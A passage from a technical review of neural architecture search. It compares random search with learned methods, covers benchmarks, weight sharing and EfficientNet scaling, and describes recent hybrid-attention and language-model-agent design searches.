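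Li and Talwalkar also wrote that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, this claim depends on the best of ten training runs, which had an error of 2.85%, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS. The ten runs averaged 3.03%.

Their comparison also included hand-designed language models. Tuning the training settings of Merity and colleagues' LSTM with ASHA lowered its perplexity from 57.3 to 56.3, about as good as the new cell ASHA had found. Another LSTM, with a hand-designed change to its output layer, reached 54.4, better than every searched cell in the comparison.

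### Reproducibility

The results for random search with weight sharing varied from run to run. On Penn Treebank, a second run with new random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, raised the perplexity from 55.5 to 56.5, which was worse than both DARTS and early stopping. On CIFAR-10, six runs had errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, averaging 2.92%, so the figure in the table is the best of the six. Even the worst run was slightly better than early stopping. The method also needed tuning. With the settings from DARTS, its finalists on CIFAR-10 had an average error of 3.45%, against 2.94% for DARTS. A larger network and longer training of the shared weights reduced this to 3.03%.

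The ranking of DARTS candidates depended on how long they were trained. Liu and colleagues had picked the winner of their four searches after training each candidate for 100 epochs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated this, the candidate that ranked first after 100 epochs came last of the four after 600, and the third-ranked candidate came first. They therefore used 600 epochs to choose between candidates in all their CIFAR-10 experiments with weight sharing, which accounts for much of the search computation in the table.

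Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. To repeat a result exactly, another team would need the search code, the code for the final evaluation, the random seeds and a record of any extra tuning. Six of the papers came with their search code, but none came with the seeds, so none of the results could be repeated exactly. Most papers reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single search. Li and Talwalkar accepted that cost was a reason for this, since their own experiments had taken several months and tens of thousands of dollars.

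### Narrow search spaces

Random choice does so well partly because people had already removed most of the bad options. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared search methods with random sampling. They ran each method with ten different seeds, then trained the resulting architectures and ten random ones from scratch. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO, a method that learns to predict an architecture's performance.

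On CIFAR-10, the random networks averaged 96.44% accuracy, against 96.62% for DARTS, 96.79% for ENAS and 96.86% for NAO. Yu and colleagues concluded that the methods perform about as well as random choice. The differences are under half a point, but ENAS and NAO did beat random choice on CIFAR-10 in their own significance tests. This is still weak evidence for the search methods, because the random architectures required no search.

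Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination they trained eight random and eight searched architectures in the same way, then calculated the relative improvement

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 combinations the result was negative, meaning that the search did worse than the average random architecture. DARTS ranged from −0.13% to 0.32%. The largest gain was 2.87%, for a method called StacNAS on the CIFAR-100 dataset, where ENAS did 3.44% worse than random.

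To see how much a search could gain, Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56% and averaged 97.03%, so a perfect search would have gained about half a point over the average of this sample. Yang and colleagues also made the space deliberately worse by replacing the efficient separable convolutions with plain ones. The average accuracy of 56 architectures from this version differed from the first sample's by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed layout mattered more than the operations a search could choose.

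Training noise can easily hide such small differences. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice, changing only the random seed, and the accuracy of each changed by 0.13 points on average. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.48 between the two runs, so changing the seed reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs. Changing the number of cells from 8 to 20, as DARTS does between the search and the final network, gave a tau of 0.54. Some architectures moved by as many as 18 places out of 32.

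### Training recipes

A new architecture often came with a new training method, so a better score could come from either. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space under different recipes. The simplest was plain training for 600 epochs. The most elaborate ran for 1,500 epochs and added techniques including cutout, random removal of paths, automatically chosen image distortions and extra classifiers partway through the network. It also widened the network, which is strictly speaking a change in architecture.

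The two recipes differed by more than three percentage points in accuracy, while the largest improvement from any search method over random sampling on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

The NASNet results show the same effect for a single training technique. Adding cutout to a small NASNet-A reduced its CIFAR-10 error from 3.41% to 2.65%, a larger difference than most of those between competing search methods. Training explains less of NASNet's lead on ImageNet. Real and colleagues found that ScheduledDropPath, the regularisation method developed for NASNet, added only 0.3 points there, while NASNet-A beat the best published hand-designed network by 1.2 points.

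### Shared weights and tabular benchmarks

A search can also fail because it scores candidates badly. To check this, researchers need the true accuracy of every architecture in the search space. A tabular benchmark is a table of these accuracies, made by training every architecture in advance. A search method can look up an accuracy instead of training a network, so running it many times takes little compute.

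Ying and colleagues released NAS-Bench-101, the first large benchmark of this kind, in 2019. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), it contains 423,624 convolutional architectures for CIFAR-10, each trained three times at each of four training lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs, for a total of more than five million trained models. *FreeREA* (2022) reports that the architectures differ only in their cell, which has at most seven nodes and nine connections and uses three operations. Building the table took about 120 TPU-years (a TPU is Google's AI chip), according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021).

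*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) introduced a smaller table that also suits weight-sharing methods. Each network cell has six connections with five possible operations on each, which gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 architectures. The table covers three image datasets, so researchers can check whether a method that works on CIFAR-10 also works on the other two.

Yu and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101 to test DARTS, ENAS and NAO, again with ten runs each. They calculated the chance that the best architecture from these runs would beat the best of ten random draws. For an architecture ranked $r$ out of $N$, this is

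$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^{10}$$

They then repeated the experiment for ENAS and NAO without weight sharing, giving the search the accuracies from the table instead.

| Method | Average accuracy | Best rank in ten runs | Chance of beating ten random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 92.21% | 57,079 | 24% |
| ENAS | 91.83% | 96,939 | 7% |
| ENAS without weight sharing | 93.54% | 4,610 | 90% |
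| NAO | 92.59% | 19,552 | 62% |
| NAO without weight sharing | 93.08% | 3,543 | 92% |

The best architecture in the table has an accuracy of 95.06%, so a narrow search space can't explain these results. ENAS used the same kind of controller in both experiments but did far better when it received accurate scores. This supports the approach of the early, compute-intensive searches, which trained each child network separately.

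Yu and colleagues also measured how well shared weights rank architectures. In the full seven-node space, the average tau between the shared-weight ranking and the true one was 0.195, so about 60% of pairs were in the right order. In a three-node space, where fewer architectures share each weight, it was 0.441. They also built a space of 32 recurrent cells for Penn Treebank and trained each cell ten times. The average tau there was −0.004, so the shared weights gave no useful information about how the cells ranked.

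Shared weights sometimes work better than this. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments on CIFAR-10, random search did better with weight sharing than with early stopping for about the same compute, so the shared scores must have carried some information. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found the benefit inconsistent across several search spaces. In one, a search guided by shared weights had a 61% chance of beating random search with the same time budget. Aging evolution without weight sharing was more reliable in most of them.

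### Wider search spaces

If random search does well because people have removed the bad options, a learned search should have a larger advantage in a space that still contains them. Bender, Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with networks designed for phones in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020). Their method, TuNAS, combines a REINFORCE controller with weight sharing. The controller starts learning only after the shared weights have trained for the first quarter of the search. They compared TuNAS with random architectures of similar speed in three search spaces.

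| Search space | Architectures | TuNAS | Best of 50 random | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10<sup>21</sup> | 76.3% | 75.4% | 0.9 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10<sup>28</sup> | 76.4% | 74.6% | 1.8 |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | 10<sup>43</sup> | 76.6% | 74.6% | 2.0 |

Random search had the larger budget, since one run of TuNAS takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random architectures. Even so, the best of 250 random architectures in the largest space reached only 74.9% accuracy. Bender and colleagues suggested that some earlier negative results might have occurred because these methods are hard to implement and tune.

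The gap grew because random search got worse, while TuNAS's accuracy hardly changed. In the smallest space, people had fixed the number of filters in each layer, using values from an earlier search. The enlarged space left these numbers for the search to choose, and TuNAS found equally good ones. It therefore saved manual work but didn't produce a much better network. Its networks were also within 0.2 points of the best architectures already known in each space. The networks in the largest space have to run about 30% faster than the others, so their accuracy is not directly comparable.

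Two more recent comparisons also favour learned search. *Neural Architecture Search of Time-to-First-Spike-Coded Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a search for networks that recognise emotions from images of the eyes. The architecture it found beat both the average of ten random architectures and the best of 100 chosen using shared weights. *AutoMem* (2026) applies evolution to the memory systems of AI agents, which are not neural networks but pose a similar search problem. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, an agent without memory scored 65.0%. Most of ten random memory designs scored lower, so a random choice usually does harm in this space, unlike in the DARTS space. The best of the ten reached 69.7%. A complete evolution run cost about half as much as evaluating all ten.

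Shukla and colleagues write in their 2026 review that random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget. They argue that only a few settings usually matter, so random trials cover the important ones better than a regular grid does. This is a good argument against grid search but a weak one against evolution or reinforcement learning, which can learn from earlier trials which settings matter.

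*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) uses aging evolution in a space broad enough to include both convolutional networks and Transformers. The search can start from a known design, such as a Transformer for language modelling, instead of a random population. If it then beats random search, part of its advantage comes from the human-designed starting point. The same caution applies to *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), where a language model designs the search space by listing 10 to 20 parts of a network and four to eight alternatives for each. Of evolution's 16 initial architectures, 11 are a seed design or small changes to it, while the random search used for comparison starts with 16 random ones.

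## EfficientNet, the turn to scaling, and where search is used now

Real and colleagues gained more accuracy by enlarging AmoebaNet than by changing the search method. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) accordingly separated design from scaling, using a search to design one small network and a formula to enlarge it.

### EfficientNet

The search used an existing space of networks for phones. Its building blocks came from MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network: each block increases the number of channels, filters every channel separately and then reduces the number again. The search scored a candidate $m$ by

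$$ACC(m) \times \left[\frac{FLOPS(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}$$

where $ACC$ is accuracy, $FLOPS$ is the number of operations per image (counting a multiplication and an addition as one, as for NASNet) and $T$ is a target of 400 million. If a network uses twice the target, its score is multiplied by $2^{-0.07} \approx 0.953$. It then needs about 5% more accuracy to break even, for example 78.7% instead of 75%.

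The result, EfficientNet-B0, had 5.3 million parameters and reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 0.39 billion operations. ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network, reached 76.0% with 4.1 billion.

A convolutional network can grow in depth (more layers), width (more channels per layer) or resolution (larger input images). Doubling the depth doubles the computation. Doubling the width quadruples it, because there are twice as many filters and each reads twice as many channels. Doubling the resolution also quadruples it, since the image has four times as many pixels. Tan and Le increased all three together:

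$$\text{depth} = \alpha^{\phi}, \quad \text{width} = \beta^{\phi}, \quad \text{resolution} = \gamma^{\phi}, \qquad \alpha \cdot \beta^2 \cdot \gamma^2 \approx 2$$

Each increase of $\phi$ by one roughly doubles the computation. The EfficientNet paper argues that a larger image needs more layers, so that each output still covers the same part of the scene, and more channels to capture the finer detail.

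A small grid search around B0 gave $\alpha = 1.2$, $\beta = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 1.15$. In one step, ten layers become twelve, 100 channels become 110, and a 224-pixel image becomes 258 pixels wide. The computation grows by a factor of

$$1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 = 1.2 \times 1.21 \times 1.3225 \approx 1.92$$

which would take B0 from 0.39 to 0.75 billion operations. Seven steps give a factor of about 96, close to the actual 95-fold difference between B0 and the largest network in the family, B7. Tan and Le expected that a search for the constants around a large model would give better ones, but considered it prohibitively expensive.

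They tested the rule by enlarging B0 in four ways:

| Network | Operations (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.4 | 77.3% |
| Four times the depth | 1.8 | 79.0% |
| Twice the width | 1.8 | 78.9% |
| Twice the resolution | 1.9 | 79.1% |
| Compound scaling (depth × 1.4, width × 1.2, resolution × 1.3) | 1.8 | 81.1% |

Compound scaling won by two percentage points, but the alternatives were extreme, such as making the network four times as deep without widening it. The test shows that very uneven scaling is wasteful, but it doesn't establish that compound scaling's constants are the best. The advantage was smaller on ResNet-50, where compound scaling reached 78.8% accuracy and extra depth alone reached 78.1%.

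B7 reached 84.3% accuracy, matching the best published convolutional network, an enlarged AmoebaNet with 557 million parameters. B7 had 66 million parameters and ran about six times as fast on a CPU. Tan and Le attributed these gains to better training settings as well as to the architecture and the scaling rule.

Bello and colleagues (2021) separated these causes in *Revisiting ResNets*. Modern training methods alone raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small, well-known changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%. With a new scaling rule that increased resolution more slowly, their ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNets and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs. The ResNets were faster despite using more operations, so the operation count in EfficientNet's search objective was a poor guide to speed on these chips. EfficientNets filter each channel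 separately, which saves arithmetic but leaves much of a TPU's capacity idle.

### Why scaling drew attention away from search

Language models gave researchers a simpler way to improve results. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell predictably with the number of parameters $N$:

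$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, as long as there is enough data and training. The shape of the network mattered much less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. By the same formula, a 3% difference is worth about 1.5 times as many parameters. That would be a useful saving for a company training a large model, but it is small beside a range of model sizes that covered six orders of magnitude.

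This result concerns the proportions of a Transformer and does not show that all kinds of network are equally good. Kaplan and colleagues also found that Transformers made better use of long contexts than LSTMs.

The second reason is the amount of compute a search would need. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training 12,800 candidates at that scale, as many as Zoph and Le's controller tried, would take about 47 million petaflop/s-days, roughly two million times the compute of their whole search. If the search can use no more compute than one full training run, each candidate gets 1/12,800 of that compute. If the model and its training data are shrunk by the same factor, each must be about 113 times smaller, so a search for a 175-billion-parameter model would have to test candidates with about 1.5 billion parameters.

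Such a search can use small models to save compute only if architectures rank in the same order at small and large scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale.

Improvements also failed to carry over between research groups. Narang and colleagues reimplemented many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Most brought no meaningful improvement, and most of those that helped were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. People had designed nearly all of these changes, so the result is evidence against small architectural changes in general rather than against automated search.

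There is also evidence on the other side. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le (2019) ran an evolutionary search that started from the Transformer and tested candidates directly on English–German translation. This was the search whose emissions Strubell and colleagues had overestimated. The resulting Evolved Transformer matched the quality of the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. Its advantage was greatest in the smallest models, at 0.7 BLEU, which made it less useful as the field moved to larger models. Narang and colleagues also tested it and did not find that it clearly helped.

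*Primer* (So and colleagues, 2021) had more success by searching over the basic operations of a language model's program. Most of the gain came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the ReLU activation function, and adding a small convolution after the projections that feed attention. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter of the training compute of the Transformer it was compared with. At 1.9 billion, it needed about a third to reach the same performance on new tasks. NVIDIA later used the squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models. A search on small models can therefore find changes that still help in models many times larger.

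Estimates of algorithmic progress also suggest that architecture matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale experiments on individual innovations explained less than a factor of ten. Allowing for gains that grow with scale raised the explained improvement to a factor of 6,930, most of which came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. The largest improvement of the period was therefore architectural, but a search that trained small models would have missed much of its value. The turn to scaling fits this account better than the view that architecture does not matter, since scaling a good design was more predictable than using small models to search for a better one.

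### Replacing attention layers in trained models

One current use of search avoids training from scratch. In a Transformer's full attention layers, each token (a word or part of a word) is compared with all earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. This takes less computation on long texts but can lose details that the model needs later. Hybrid models use both kinds, so their designers have to decide which layers keep full attention.

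Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) searched for this placement in *Jet-Nemotron*. They started from a trained model and kept the weights of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They then searched in stages for which layers should keep full attention, which type of linear attention worked best, and what dimensions it should have. The 2-billion-parameter result was about as accurate as leading models of similar size and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast with very long inputs. They compared their layer placement with even spacing, not with random search.

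*DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search stages processed 200 billion tokens. Its own method uses 12.3 million, which takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. The method starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 36 layers, and gives each layer up to three options: full attention, attention to only the latest 512 tokens, or linear attention.

DASH mixes the options with softmax weights, as DARTS does, but trains the linear layers beforehand to imitate the originals. All network weights then stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts only the scores of the options, so DASH avoids the nested problem of DARTS. It minimises

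$$D_{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{hybrid}) + \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{o} p_{o}^{(l)} c_o$$

The first term measures how far the hybrid's predictions depart from those of the original model. In the second term, $p_o^{(l)}$ is the weight of option $o$ in layer $l$, and $c_o$ is the option's penalty: 1 for full attention, 0.125 for the 512-token window and 0 for linear attention. A layer with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 adds $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.125 \approx 0.54$ to the total. A larger $\lambda$ gives a model with a lower total penalty.

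The search must still reduce each mixture to a single option, and DARTS often failed at this step. Chen and colleagues gradually sharpen the softmax during the search so that one option dominates before the final choice. In the setting that used the least compute, this cut the number of layers where no option clearly dominated from nine to four.

Training the final model takes a further 600 million tokens, about ten hours on two GPUs. For a controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues trained each hybrid on 300 million tokens and tested it on RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in long texts. The original model scores 91.1. The budget is the total resources allowed for attention, so a budget of 5 allows five full-attention layers.

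| Budget | Even spacing | GA-S2 | DASH, full or linear | DASH, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 18.5 | 58.1 | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| 9 | 65.2 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| About 18 | 78.0 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

GA-S2 adds full-attention layers one at a time, guided by how closely the hybrid's predictions match the original model's. DASH has a large lead over it only at the smallest budget. Even there, a related selector that Chen and colleagues did not rerun has a published score of 70.8, compared with 73.6 for DASH with the same amount of final training. Chen and colleagues did not include random search, although scoring thousands of random placements by the same measure would take little compute because the weights are fixed.

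The speed gain depends on the length of the text. With 32,000 tokens of context, the hybrid that needs the least compute generates each token in 22 milliseconds, compared with 50 for the original model. With 4,000 tokens, the length used for the RULER tests, the hybrid still takes 22 milliseconds but the original takes only 15. The saving in search compute is also not a like-for-like comparison, because Chen and colleagues ran about 50 searches in all, and Jet-Nemotron's 200 billion tokens covered a broader search that included the design of the attention layer itself.

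*Neural Attention Search Linear* (Deng, Winje and colleagues, 2026) chooses the type of attention separately for each block of tokens. During training, the network learns which parts of a text need full attention, so the pattern can differ between texts.

### Searching mixtures of experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a gate sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so most of the parameters are not used for any given input. The experts normally share one architecture. In *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts*, Babkin and Bakhteev (2026) searched for a separate cell for each expert and for the kinds of data it should receive. They first grouped the data into clusters, then trained a model to predict how well an architecture would do on each cluster, so the search had to train only the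 most promising candidates.

Their main test was small. It mixed photographs from CIFAR-100 with images of house numbers, used two experts, and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The method reached 64.0% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for two copies of a DARTS network and 55.5% for random search over 200 pairs of architectures.

The random search baseline also had to use a random division of the data between the experts. In an ablation, almost all of the gain came from the better division, and very little from giving the experts different architectures. When Babkin and Bakhteev used a gate that learns during training, as language models do, all the methods scored about 63%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that searching for different expert architectures would improve a large language model.

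### Language-model agents as designers

Language models can also write architectures as program code, so the search isn't limited to a fixed set of operations. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposes complete networks and their training settings. Each network is trained briefly, and the model receives the results before it proposes more. After up to 160 networks, it builds a search space around the best one, and aging evolution tests up to 160 combinations of parts.

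The system beat the published baselines, which included expert designs and earlier search methods, on 11 of 17 tasks ranging from image recognition to predicting the results of chess games. The 17 runs cost $988 in total, $220 for the language model and the rest for rented GPUs. The tasks were small, and every network had to train on a GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory.

Most of the gains came from the language model rather than from evolution. Its best network beat the published baselines on ten tasks before any evolution. Over ten repetitions on six of the tasks, evolution brought a significant improvement on three. On CIFARTile, a puzzle made of small photographs, it reduced the average error from 10.3% to 9.1%. Changes to the architecture also contributed more than training settings. On the same task, tuning only the settings of the model's first network left an error of 57%, while changing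 the architecture as well reduced it to 11%.

Random search, one of the baselines here, beat evolution on three of the six tasks and lost on the other three. The search space made a much larger difference. On CIFARTile, random search had an error of 11.3% after 160 trials in the space that the language model had built, compared with 69.1% after 1,000 trials in einspace, a very broad space of basic operations. The language model thus narrowed the search space, which people had done for NASNet and DARTS. Weaker language models sometimes failed at this step and produced faulty alternatives.

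In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to design networks. In each of 22 cycles, the model wrote small image classifiers and was then fine-tuned on those that were accurate and sufficiently new. The average accuracy of its networks on CIFAR-10 after one epoch rose from 28% to 49%, while simple hand-written networks typically reached 35–45%. One epoch is a very short proxy for full training, and Khalid and colleagues do not present the system as a complete search method.

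Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had a single agent work on improving an unusual vision Transformer that computes attention between channels instead of between positions in the image. The agent proposed a change, wrote the code, ran the experiment and kept the change only if accuracy improved. It ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. People set the goals, moved the agent on to harder datasets and sometimes corrected how it worked.

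Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, but about 80% of that gain came from the first accepted change, in which the agent added a feed-forward layer to each attention block. Nearly every Transformer already has this layer, so much of the improvement reflects a weak starting point. Progress later slowed. In one stretch of 29 experiments, the agent accepted six changes with an average gain of 0.17 points, not much more than the variation between random seeds that Yang and colleagues had measured.

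Once the agent could read research papers, the share of its proposals that changed the code rather than just the settings rose from 5% to 76%. Safdar and Saadeldin changed its instructions at the same time, so the papers may not be the only cause. On ImageNet, 18 experiments raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, with 4.4 million more parameters. EfficientNet-B1 had reached 79.1% in 2019 with about a third as many parameters, though its design was not restricted to channel attention as the agent's changes were.

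Safdar and Saadeldin blame the slow progress partly on the rule for accepting changes. Keeping only the current best design is greedy hill climbing, without the population of alternatives that aging evolution has. Some training settings that had helped on CIFAR-10 hurt performance on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, and the agent retested them only after a person told it to. The study compared each design with the agent's previous best, but not with a random search or a human researcher given the same budget, so it cannot show how much the agent's judgement contributed.
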